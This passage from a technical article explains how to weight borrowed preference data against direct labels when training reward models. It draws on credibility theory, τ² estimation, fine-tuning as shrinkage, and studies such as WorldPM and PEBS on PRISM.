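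With few groups, the formula often returns zero even when τ² is not zero. If K is 23, the estimate is zero about one time in six with five groups of 40 labels, and 41% of the time with five groups of ten. A zero estimate forces complete pooling, so every group gets the general mean no matter how many direct labels it has. A developer who sees a zero should therefore treat it as a failure to detect a difference and look at the upper end of the interval. Setting negative values to zero also makes the estimate too high on average, because the overestimates and underestimates balanced before that step.

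The harm from a wrong τ² depends on whether n, the number of direct labels, is larger than K. With K = 23 and 40 labels, the typical error is 6.0 points at the right weight, 7.6 with direct labels alone and 10.0 with the general mean alone. With ten labels, the general mean does better than direct labels alone. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) regard overestimating τ as often the less harmful mistake. That holds for a group with more than K labels, but for a group with fewer, relying entirely on its noisy labels would add more error than ignoring them.

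One remedy is to rule out zero as an estimate of τ². Some analysts replace a zero with a small constant such as 0.01, but for rates this would imply a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a substantial assumption. Bayes modal estimation instead moves an estimate of zero up by about one standard error. Both methods overestimate τ² when the groups really are alike.

A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on τ and averages the weight over all plausible values, in proportion to how well each explains the data. Unlike the other methods, it accounts for uncertainty in the variance. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* points out that analysts almost always ignore this uncertainty and plug in a single estimate.

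Röver and colleagues suggest a half-normal prior for τ, which is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. It allows small values, including zero, and makes very large ones unlikely. They advise against the inverse-gamma prior, a traditional choice for variances, because it excludes zero heterogeneity and the results often depend heavily on its settings. For effects measured in log-odds, the units of a reward model's score gaps, they discuss a half-normal prior with scale 0.5. Half its probability lies below τ = 0.34, and 95% lies below 0.98. For a single preference rate near 50%, K is about 4/τ², so these values correspond to K of about 35 and 4.

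Converted to the scale of rates, this prior has a scale of about 0.12. In the four versions of the five-group example, it gives average weights of 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.40, compared with 0, 0.06, 0.24 and 0.38 from the subtraction formula. One label no longer decides whether the groups' own data count. But much of this stability comes from the prior, which implied an average weight of 0.49 before any rates were observed, and 200 labels only partly shifted that weight. The prior's original scale of 0.5 also comes from medical research, and tastes in chatbot answers may not vary by a similar amount. A developer should therefore base the prior on evidence, such as how much earlier groups differed on similar questions, and report how the weight changes under a narrower and a wider prior.

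Clinical statisticians already work this way with very few groups. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software that turns earlier trials into a prior for a new one. In an example with three earlier trials, it puts a half-normal prior with scale 1 on τ and keeps the whole distribution of τ for reviewers to inspect. Together, the three trials carry as much weight as about 43 patients in the new trial.

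### Variation that only looks like a difference in taste

Every method so far estimates τ² from the spread that the sampling variance does not explain, so if the sampling variance is wrong, the estimate of τ² is wrong too.

With yes-or-no labels, a group that chose the concise answer five times out of five has an estimated sampling variance of zero, so weighting by the inverse of that variance would give it infinite weight. Efron and Morris avoided this problem by replacing each rate y with √n·arcsin(2y − 1), which has a variance close to 1 for almost any true rate. With 45 trials, its standard deviation stays within 0.036 of 1 for true rates from 15% to 85%. With only a handful of labels per group, fitting the beta-binomial model directly to the counts is safer, and it estimates μ and K together.

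Groups may also have answered different questions. If each group's comparisons are a separate random draw from the same large pool, the ordinary sampling variance already accounts for this. But suppose each group answered ten comparisons on each of four prompts, and the rate at which people prefer the concise answer varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The random choice of prompts then adds about 0.04/4 = 0.01 to the variance between groups. If τ² is also 0.01, the developer's estimate of it will be nearly twice the true value, giving a K of about 12 instead of 23.

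Giving all groups some of the same questions prevents this. Otherwise, the developer can add an effect for each prompt to the mixed model, or compare each group's choices with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone's data for the same prompts. Efron and Morris made the equivalent comparison for toxoplasmosis, measuring each city's infections relative to the number expected from the ages of the people tested there.

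Inconsistent raters are harder to deal with. Suppose two people would both choose the concise answer 80% of the time if they paid attention, but one of them answers at random in 40% of comparisons. That person will choose it only 68% of the time, and the 12-point gap will look like a difference in taste however many labels they provide. Asking the same questions twice can reveal the inconsistency, because the careless rater will change their answers more often.

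Errors shared by all the labels from one sitting cause a similar problem, because the subtraction formula counts them as real variation between raters. In the earlier example of ten correlated labels, the formula estimates τ² at 0.033 instead of 0.01 and recommends a weight of 0.61 instead of the correct 0.19. The typical error is then 13.4 points, worse than the 10.0 from ignoring the rater's labels. Having people judge again three days later, as the memory study did, is a good safeguard. If each rater's moods in the two sessions are independent, the covariance across raters between the two sessions' averages estimates τ² without the session effects. This estimate would still count a stable habit of careless answering as a difference in taste.

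### One borrowed source and one target

Many developers have only one borrowed source, such as an AI judge or a crowd dataset, and one target. They therefore have only one gap between source and target to use in estimating how large such gaps usually are.

Suppose the source prefers the concise answer 75% of the time and the target 60%, and both have so many labels that sampling error is negligible. The Q-profile interval for τ runs from 5 percentage points to more than 50, the largest standard deviation a rate can have. K could therefore be anything from almost zero to about 100. More labels would not narrow this range, because sampling error is already negligible. With a realistic number of target labels, the range would be wider.

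With only two groups, a Bayesian analysis needs real prior information about τ. As τ grows, the likelihood of the single gap between the groups falls only as fast as 1/τ, so the area under the curve is infinite. A flat prior on τ therefore gives no valid answer with fewer than three groups, as Röver and colleagues note. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) says that combining only two differing studies "may be considered an unsolved problem".

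An informative prior on τ produces an answer, but the answer depends largely on the prior. *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (2018) combines a randomised study of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease with a more precise observational one. Under a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, borrowing shortens the interval for the randomised study's effect to 66% of its length, as if the study had 129% more data. The equivalent gain in data would be about 640% if τ were known to be zero, and 20% if it were 0.98, a value that is high but possible under the same prior.

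The developer can sometimes find more gaps to measure. A borrowed dataset can be split into many groups if it includes rater identities, but otherwise it counts as one. Earlier targets also help if the developer kept their labels and the borrowed source judged the same questions. The average squared gap between that source and 20 earlier targets, minus sampling error, directly estimates how far the source tends to be from a target.

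With only one target, the developer can instead compare it with the source on many separate preferences, such as length, tone and formatting. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, used this approach to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 categories from a single sample of 10 to 10,000 observations. They shrank the observed frequencies toward equal ones. The weight on the equal frequencies was the total sampling variance divided by the total squared gap between the observed and equal frequencies. This worked well in all four simulated settings, while fixed pseudo-counts of ½ or 1 did very well in two and failed completely in another. For preferences, the method assumes that the size of the source's gaps from the target on length and tone is a fair guide to the size of its gap on formatting. A source that matches the target on everything except length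 would get too much weight on length and too little on the rest.

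## What the weight means inside a reward model

The credibility weight Z has so far mixed two estimates of a single number, such as how often a target prefers the concise answer. A reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and none of them alone stores a preference for concise answers, so a developer who wants to give direct labels a weight of 30% must first decide what to average.

### Three places to apply the weight

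The developer can train one model on all the labels and multiply the loss of every borrowed example by a factor a between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

(sum of direct losses) + a × (sum of borrowed losses).

Another option is to fit parameters θ₀ to the borrowed data, then train on the direct labels alone with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from θ₀:

(sum of direct losses) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

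The developer can instead train a separate model on each source and average the two models' scores, with weight Z on the model trained on direct feedback and 1 − Z on the one trained on borrowed data.

In the simplest case these are the same method. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, the labels are normally distributed around it, and the loss for a label x is (x − θ)². Let X̄ be the average of the n direct labels and Ȳ the average of the m borrowed ones. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

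- (nX̄ + amȲ) / (n + am) for loss weighting,
- (nX̄ + λȲ) / (n + λ) for the parameter penalty,
- ZX̄ + (1 − Z)Ȳ for score averaging.

The three agree when am = λ = K and Z = n/(n + K). K is therefore the total weight of the borrowed pool, measured in direct labels.

With Bradley–Terry labels, the three methods can already disagree. Suppose the target picks the concise answer in 10 of 10 comparisons, while the rate is 60% in the borrowed data, which has a total weight of 24 labels. Loss weighting estimates the target's rate at 72%, a penalty of matching strength estimates it at 71%, and score averaging gives 100%. A model fitted only to the ten unanimous choices has no finite best score gap, because a larger gap always makes those choices more probable, so the averaged gap is infinite too. In practice the developer would stop training while the gap was still finite, but the average would then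 depend on when training stopped. Li and Huang (2026), in *Regularization Using Synthetic Data for High-Dimensional Inference*, prove that down-weighted extra data can guarantee a finite estimate in logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model, even when the direct data alone would not.

### How much each borrowed example should count

Let b be the systematic bias, the gap between the rate the borrowed labels converge to and the target's true rate. If borrowed labels are as noisy as direct ones, the borrowed average has a mean squared error of b² + σ²/m, and the direct average has σ²/n. The best mixture weights each source by the inverse of its error, so the ratio of borrowed to direct weight should be

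am/n = (σ²/n) / (b² + σ²/m).

The n cancels, which leaves

a = 1 / (1 + mb²/σ²).

The table shows the result for a bias of 10 percentage points (b = 0.1) and σ² = 0.24.

| Borrowed labels (m) | Loss factor (a) | Total weight (am) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 23.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.00024 | 24.0 |

The total weight can never exceed σ²/b², which is 24 here. The last 99,000 borrowed labels are together worth less than one direct label.

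Plain pooling sets a to 1, which counts each borrowed label as much as a direct one. With 200 direct labels and 100,000 borrowed ones, the borrowed data gets 99.8% of the weight, and the estimate is typically off by 10.0 percentage points. Using the direct labels alone gives a typical error of 3.5 points, so pooling is almost three times as bad as deleting the borrowed data. With a = 0.00024, the typical error is 3.3 points. This is only slightly better than using the direct labels alone, because the borrowed data then counts as just 24 direct labels, far fewer than the 200 already available.

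Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive this trade-off for estimating a mean and then test it on real classifiers. In one experiment, they trained neural networks to classify the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the borrowed data. Training on both sources with the best weight beat training on either alone, and error kept falling as they added borrowed reviews. Without weighting, adding more borrowed reviews could increase the error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar result for reward models. Training on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined did not beat training on a curated mixture. But curation also changed the quality of the labels, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting.

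Jain and colleagues set the borrowed data's share of the total loss, and that share has to fall as direct labels accumulate. The factor a does not depend on n, so a developer can fix it once and keep collecting direct labels. But it does depend on b, which the developer has to estimate from questions that both the source and the target have answered. Jain and colleagues avoid estimating b by trying several shares and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out target data. They also fit curves to the error of models trained on each source separately, and these curves predicted the effect of the share reasonably well in most of their experiments.

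### Some comparisons contain more information than others

The 24 labels in this calculation are 24 answers to the same yes-or-no question. Real training comparisons differ in how much they reveal. Suppose a pair's score gap is βx, where x is how much the two answers differ on some feature, such as length, and β is the value the target places on that feature. If p is the probability that the target picks the first answer, the comparison's information about β is

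p(1 − p)x².

This is the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, or how sharply the loss rises when β moves away from its best value. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, sum it over all comparisons to get the Fisher information. With enough labels, the variance of the fitted β is about one divided by that sum.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.0475 when the target would pick one answer 95% of the time, so five easy comparisons contain about as much information as one hard one. Shen and colleagues compare the easy ones to watching a chess champion play a beginner. The factor x² matters just as much. Comparing two answers of equal length provides no information about a preference for length, and 100,000 comparisons whose answers differ by a tenth of a unit contain about as much information as 1,000 whose answers differ by a whole unit. To estimate the value placed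 on a feature, a developer should therefore replace the sampling variance σ²/n in the credibility formula with one divided by the total information. A developer who counts labels instead may give the wrong source the larger weight.

Choosing comparisons only because they are close can work worse than choosing them at random. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added small batches of human and AI-judge labels to a reward model. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They measured how much a language model would lose by following the fitted reward instead of one fitted to a large human sample. The loss was 0.0134 when they picked the pairs nearest to 50–50 and 0.0049 when they picked pairs at random, probably because many of the near-ties were between answers that hardly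 differed.

Du and colleagues also calculate how much information an AI judge's label contains once the model allows for the judge's bias. They write the judge's score gap as the human one plus a bias term and estimate both. With a single feature and a single kind of bias, the information about the feature falls from I to I(1 − ρ²), where ρ measures how closely the two vary together across comparisons. If a judge favours long answers and the correct answers are usually the longer ones, so that ρ is 0.9, 100,000 judge labels contain as much information about the value of correctness as 19,000 would if there were no bias to estimate. They give no information about the target's taste for length, since any pattern in the judge's choices between longer and shorter answers could be bias.

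Selecting comparisons by this adjusted information reduced the loss by 29% relative to the same method without the adjustment, averaged over 17 judges. The practical benefit looks smaller, because accuracy at predicting human choices rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%. The method also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and judges to learn the biases. In a simulation with less of this earlier data than new data, the adjustment made the results worse.

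### Why one weight is not enough

Borrowed data can be accurate for one feature and biased for another. Suppose a reward model scores answers on correctness and length, and the direct labels estimate each coefficient with a variance of 0.04. The borrowed pool is so large that its variance is negligible, but it has a bias of 0.05 on correctness and 0.6 on length. The best weight for the direct estimate of each coefficient is b²/(b² + 0.04), where b is the borrowed pool's bias on that feature.

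| Method | Direct weight, correctness | Direct weight, length | Error, correctness | Error, length | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labels only | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Best single weight | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| Separate weights | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.038 |

The borrowed data is an excellent guide to correctness, but it is also biased toward length. A developer with only one weight has to ignore most of the data to keep that bias out. Borrowing with a single weight helps as much as collecting 22% more direct labels, compared with 109% more for separate weights.

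Statistical methods with matrix weights only partly solve this. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that moves a target estimate toward a pooled one, using the covariances of the two sources to set how far it moves in each direction. The method then scales the whole move by a single number, calculated from the total disagreement between the sources. In the example, the variances are the same for both features, so the matrix treats correctness and length alike. If the observed disagreement equals its expected value, the scaling factor is 0.18, which is again the best single weight. The method would find that weight without using the biases as inputs, but it would not find a separate weight for each feature.

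A few hundred direct labels are far too few to estimate a separate bias for every feature of a language model. A developer can still treat style and substance differently by choosing which borrowed comparisons to keep. If the two answers in each borrowed pair are equally long, x is zero for length, so in a linear model trained with loss weighting, only the direct labels determine the length coefficient. The total error in the example would then be 0.042, close to the best possible. The developer would only need to know that the source is unreliable about length, not how unreliable it is.

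### Where the methods part in neural networks

Loss weights can have little effect in large networks. A network that can fit all 100,200 labels in the earlier example can bring every loss close to zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by 0.00024 barely changes which parameters are best. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affected networks early in training, but the effect faded over repeated passes through data the network could fit. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that when this penalty is very weak, training on data the network can separate leads to the same margin between classes whatever the weights.

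Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early effect. In a simplified network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the product of its strength in the data and its weight. Weights therefore change the order of learning but not the end point. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each common digit and ten of each rare one. The network learned to tell the rare digits apart by about step 70 with weights and step 183 without them.

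These experiments used classification tasks, and preference data is messier. If two people make opposite choices on the same pair, no network can fit both, so the weight still matters. A single pass through the data also leaves less opportunity to memorise it. The intended weight is most likely to have little effect on the result when a developer runs many passes over a small direct dataset.

A parameter penalty applies throughout training, but it measures the distance between parameters, when the relevant distance is between scores. Two networks can have very different parameters and give identical scores, for instance if they have the same internal units in a different order. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) tests such a penalty on image classifiers and compares it to Stein's shrinkage, but acknowledges that the idea of "true parameters"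 does not carry over easily to deep networks. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), a network trained on satellite images with this penalty first moved away from the original model's behaviour and then back toward it, so the same λ implied different amounts of shrinkage at different times.

Loss weighting on a large borrowed pool avoids this problem because it penalises changes in predictions. Li and Huang keep the pool's total weight fixed by dividing its loss by m, the same form as the power priors of Bayesian statistics. As m grows, the borrowed loss becomes a penalty on the gap between the model's predicted choice probabilities and those in the borrowed data. Reordering a network's internal units would not change this penalty.

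Score averaging also works on outputs, but its result depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a direct model overfits its few labels and scores answer A 3 points above answer B, while the borrowed model scores B 1 point above A. With a direct weight of 0.3, A still wins by 0.2 points. The developer should check that each model's score gaps match observed choice rates before averaging them.

If the direct model starts from the borrowed one and stays close to it, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging their scores. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that a sufficiently wide transformer, the type of network behind language models, responds almost linearly to the parameter changes made in fine-tuning. Moving a fraction Z of the way from the borrowed parameters to the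 fine-tuned ones then gives roughly the weighted average of the two models' scores. The proof assumes squared-error loss and a small learning rate, so a developer should compare the two averages on some real answers before relying on this approximation.

### Fine-tuning as shrinkage

Developers often train a reward model on borrowed data first and then continue training it on direct labels. This procedure has no explicit weight, but it pulls the final parameters toward those learned from the borrowed data, because the second stage starts there and stops before fully fitting the direct labels.

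In the case with one parameter, each training step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the direct average. That fraction is ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the average loss. After T steps, the weight on the direct labels is

Z = 1 − (1 − ηh)^T.

If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, 35 steps give Z = 0.30, the right weight for ten labels when K is 23. About 220 steps give 0.89, the right weight for the 200 labels in the earlier example. After 1,000 steps, the borrowed estimate has almost no weight. The learning rate and the stopping time therefore set the credibility weight, even if the developer chose them for other reasons.

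The link to the parameter penalty is close in linear models. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) shows that training in very small steps for a total time t (corresponding to the learning rate times the number of steps) gives an estimation error at most 1.69 times that of a penalty with strength 1/t. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) shows an equivalence for linear regression on a sequence of tasks, where training on each task starts from the previous one's parameters. Sun and Raskutti extend the argument more loosely to transformers.

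Early stopping and an explicit penalty both shrink the estimate, so using them together can shrink it too much. In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), stopping early reduced the error only when the penalty was below its best value. A developer who has already tuned the penalty λ should let training finish.

Fine-tuning gives different features different weights, based on how much information the direct comparisons carry about each feature, regardless of how biased the borrowed data is. If the direct comparisons never differ on a feature, that feature has zero curvature and keeps its borrowed value. A feature with high curvature moves quickly to the value in the direct labels. In the example with correctness and length, the direct labels are equally informative about both, so fine-tuning would move both at the same rate and could do no better than the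 best single weight.

The usual way to choose a stopping time is to hold out some direct labels and stop training when the loss on them stops falling. With 50 held-out labels, however, the standard error of measured accuracy is about seven percentage points, and those labels can't be used for training. Research on image classification offers a rough guide. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) finds that classifiers do better with a smaller effective learning rate when the borrowed data resembles the target's, as the formula would predict. On less similar datasets, a penalty toward the pretrained parameters had little advantage over an ordinary penalty toward zero.

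### Evidence from pretrained reward models

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the best recent test on reward models. They trained language models on 15 million comparisons inferred from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and then fine-tuned them on three smaller preference datasets. They stopped each fine-tuning run at the lowest loss on held-out data from that dataset. The table shows how many percentage points the forum training added to average accuracy across 18 tests, compared with fine-tuning the same language model without it.

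| Fine-tuning dataset | Comparisons | Gain, 7-billion-parameter model | Gain, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Borrowing helped most where the fine-tuning data was scarcest, as credibility theory predicts, but the datasets also differ in content and quality, so size may not explain the whole pattern. Even the smallest dataset has far more labels than one person could provide. Wang and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with training on both sources together with a weighted loss, so the experiment supports borrowing but does not show that fine-tuning is the best way to do it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar two-stage recipe, with 150,000 manually labelled examples in the second stage.

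The gains were also uneven across features. For the larger model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, forum training added 7.2 points on choosing correct answers to mathematics problems but only 1.9 on predicting people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Before fine-tuning, the larger model got steadily better at recognising correct answers and spotting deliberate flaws as it trained on more forum data, but its predictions of subjective preferences stopped improving early or got worse.

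Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum data and the tests conflict over style. As forum training continued, the model relied less on length, but the crowd votes and AI judgements in the tests were sensitive to it. Controlling for length and formatting revealed the larger model's advantage over the smaller one on most of the subjective tests, but more forum data still brought no improvement. The sources therefore probably disagree about other things too. A developer who borrows from forums has good reason to rely on them more for correctness than for taste, and to use scarce direct labels on pairs of correct answers that differ in style.

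## Borrowing from other raters through calibration and shared reward components

If a preference dataset records who gave each label, a developer can treat each rater as a borrowed group. With hundreds of raters, the developer can estimate τ², the spread of true preferences between people, fairly precisely. The PRISM dataset, for example, gives each participant an identifier that stays the same across conversations. Its participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 0 to 100.

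To borrow from other raters, the developer must assume that they share something with the target. One assumption is that everyone ranks answers the same way but uses the rating scale differently. A weaker one is that everyone's taste is a mix of the same few components in different proportions.

### A line for each rater

Two people can agree that an answer is good and still score it 70 and 95. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the credibility formula to this kind of difference. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, starts with a shared reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, which gives each answer a reward r. It then models the score from rater j as

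score = αⱼ × r + βⱼ + noise.

If r is measured relative to the average reward of the rater's own answers, the offset βⱼ is the score the rater gives an average answer. The slope αⱼ is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of reward. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares.
2. Calculate the sampling variance V of each line's offset and slope. For the offset it is σ²/nⱼ. For the slope it is σ²/nⱼ divided by the variance of r among the answers that rater scored.
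3. Estimate τ² for the slopes and for the offsets with the subtraction formula, using the average V as the sampling variance.
4. Average the fitted slopes and offsets over all raters, weighting each by 1/V.
5. Move each rater's slope and offset toward these averages, with weight τ²/(τ² + V) on the rater's own value.

The shared reward model never changes, so the procedure takes almost no compute. Step 4 uses weights of 1/V, whereas the Bühlmann–Straub model would use 1/(τ² + V). With 1/V weights, a rater with 144 ratings influences the average slope 24 times as much as a rater with six, if their rewards vary equally. By the estimates below, Bühlmann–Straub weights would reduce that to about four times.

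On PRISM, the standard deviation between raters is about 11 points for the offsets and about 5 points per unit of reward for the slopes. The noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. The credibility constant K for the offset is the noise variance divided by the offset variance, 23.5²/115.7, or about 5 ratings. Raj reports that V for the slope is up to four times τ² for the raters with the fewest ratings (six), which implies a K of about 24. The table shows the resulting weights on a rater's own values.

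| Ratings from this person | Weight on own offset | Weight on own slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 144 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Suppose the average rater gives an average answer 60 points and adds 10 per unit of reward. A new rater's first six ratings fit a line with an offset of 80 and a slope of 20. PEBS would use an offset of 71 and a slope of 12. It keeps the slope closer to the average because six ratings are enough to show that someone is generous but provide little evidence of how sharply that person separates good answers from bad ones. For an answer one unit above average, PEBS predicts 83 points, compared with 70 from the average line and 100 from the rater's own.

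### What the PRISM test found

Raj tested PEBS on the 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings, predicting each fifth of a person's ratings from the other four fifths. A single line for everyone had a typical error of 25.52 points. Separate lines for each rater reduced it to 23.73, and shrunken lines reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.6% below the single line's error. Shrunken lines were more accurate than separate lines for 77% of raters. About four fifths of the improvement came from giving each rater a line, and the rest came from shrinkage. With a K of 5, shrinkage should add little for people with dozens of ratings, since they need little information from other raters.

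The offset accounts for most of the gain. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain remained when the rewards carried no information, because it comes from knowing which raters give high scores regardless of the answer. Knowing this helps predict a score, but it matters much less when a reward model compares two answers for the same person, because the offset cancels. The slope changes the gap between the two scores, but PEBS leaves their order unchanged as long as the slope is positive.

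The gain depends on which ratings are held out for testing. It was 7.55% when the test used each person's latest ratings and 5.88% when it used ratings from conversations excluded from the fit. About a third of the original gain therefore seems to come from something that ratings in the same conversation share, such as the topic or the rater's mood. Such shared factors would violate the credibility formula's assumption of independent errors. A developer who relies on the random split would overestimate how much PEBS helps in new conversations.

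PRISM's second weakness for this purpose is that its participants did not judge the same prompts, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out. A high offset could therefore reflect a generous rater or questions that were easy to answer well, unless the shared reward model fully captures the difference in quality. The replication on PluriHarms eases this concern, because 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts and PEBS still reduced the error by 9.66%.

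On PluriHarms, however, shrinking the offsets alone or the slopes alone gave worse predictions than the single line, probably because offsets and slopes compensate for each other in these data. If a rater's line starts low and rises steeply, combining the low start with an average slope makes most predictions too low. PEBS shrinks the two separately, which is safe on PRISM because their correlation across raters is only 0.09. When the correlation is strong, the developer should shrink them together, using their covariance.

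Raj also checked whether demographic groups could replace individual lines. Of age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English, only gender had a detectable relationship with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Shrinking toward the average of demographically similar people would therefore add very little on PRISM. The result also gives some support to exchangeability, since the recorded facts about raters barely predict how they will use the scale.

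### How much an estimated τ² costs

PEBS has to estimate τ², so it cannot match an ideal version, or oracle, that knows the true value. Raj proves a limit on the loss for the slopes. With k raters,

error with estimated τ² ≤ (1 + c/k) × error with known τ² + a remainder,

where c is at most (64/3)(1 + M)², M is the largest value of V/τ² for any rater, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as k grows.

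The proof reuses the error formula behind the credibility weight, ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ², with ω = t/(t + V), where t is the developer's estimate of τ². The error is smallest at t = τ², where the curve is flat, so a small mistake in t raises the error in proportion to the square of the mistake. The average squared mistake in τ̂² shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and so does the added error. For example, if V equals τ² and the developer overestimates τ² by 11%, the error rises by only 0.3%. On PRISM, the REML and subtraction-formula estimates of τ² differed by 3.5% for the slopes and 11.1% for the offsets, so the choice of method hardly matters with this many raters.

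The guarantee is weak. With M at about 4, c can be as large as 533, which for 1,394 raters allows an error 38% above the oracle's before adding the remainder. For 100 raters with the same M, the theorem would allow more than six times the oracle's error. In simulations modelled on PRISM, the average loss was much smaller, at 0.2% for 1,394 raters and about 4% for 100.

The theorem also assumes that the true slopes are normally distributed around a known mean, that the fitted slopes are normally distributed around the true ones with known variances, and that τ² comes from a separate set of raters. In practice, PEBS estimates τ² and the mean from the same raters it then adjusts, which the simulations cover but the proof does not. Neither the proof nor the simulations can show that real raters satisfy the remaining assumptions, because both assume them.

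### Forecasting the gain, and where the forecast fails

A developer can estimate the benefit of PEBS before using it. Replacing the average offset with the credibility estimate should lower the mean squared error from τ² to τ²(1 − Z), a reduction of τ²Z. Raj adds the corresponding term for the slopes, multiplied by the variance of the rewards, and averages over raters. For a PRISM participant with 30 ratings, the offset term is 115.7 × 0.86, or about 100. The single line has a typical error of 25.52 points. Subtracting the offset term from 25.52² and taking the square root gives 23.5 points, which is 8% lower.

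The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the measured gain on four datasets of numerical ratings. One of these matches is uninformative because the dataset's groups were so large that shrinkage did nothing. For another dataset, OASST2, the measured gain was 8.33% in this test but 1.21% in a test with different inputs, different raters and a different way of holding out data. The formula can therefore predict the result of a particular test very closely, but the developer can't use it to determine which test resembles real use.

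On MultiPref, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but PEBS achieved 0.47%. Raters in that dataset choose one of five ordered options to say which answer they prefer and how strongly. Raj concludes that such data violate the assumption of normally distributed differences. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Bühlmann's proof requires only correct variances. The forecast is essentially τ²Z, so a miss this large suggests that much of the estimated τ² was variation that did not carry over to new labels. Variances are hard to estimate from ordered options because the step from "slightly better" to "much better" may not mean the same thing to every rater, and the noise is smaller near the ends of the scale. A model of the choice probabilities, such as the beta-binomial for yes-or-no labels, would suit these data better.

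PEBS also failed when raters had very few ratings. It was worse than the single line at around three ratings per person and better only from five. Separate lines needed 20 to match it. Raj attributes the dip to the trade-off between bias and variance, but with correct variances the formula's expected error, τ²(1 − Z), can never exceed the τ² from using the average, so the estimated variances must have been wrong. The slopes are the likely cause, because a slope fitted to three ratings depends heavily on how far apart their rewards are. If the rewards nearly coincide, V becomes very large, and a few such raters can dominate the average V in step 3. Raj recommends using the single line until a person has given five ratings. Shrinking only the offset for the first few ratings might also avoid the problem, at least on PRISM, where offsets provide most of the gain.

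The largest losses came from an experiment without individual raters. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as five raters. The shared reward model was trained to predict coherence, and the table shows how PEBS changed the error on coherence scores for four base models.

| Base model | Change in error |
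|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% |

In the two models with large losses, the predicted scores hardly varied between answers, so the data could not determine a slope. Training on verbosity instead restored the gain on coherence for all four models but produced losses on verbosity. The experiment also violates two of the method's assumptions. Coherence and verbosity are not exchangeable, since they are known in advance to measure different things, and five groups are too few to estimate τ² reliably. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using PEBS on people. With real raters, PEBS reduced the error for all three base models tested on both PRISM and PluriHarms. Still, a developer should check that the shared model's rewards vary before fitting slopes to them.

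### Learning reward components from everyone

PEBS cannot help a user who prefers the answer that most people rank second. P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, reduced the error on whole held-out PRISM conversations by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. This suggests that people differ in more than how they use the rating scale.

Several research groups proposed nearly the same solution in 2025. The reward for user h is a weighted sum of d shared components,

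r_h = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d,

where each φ is a score that a neural network assigns to the answer and the weights w belong to the user. Training on everyone's comparisons sets the network and the existing users' weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression on the differences in component scores.

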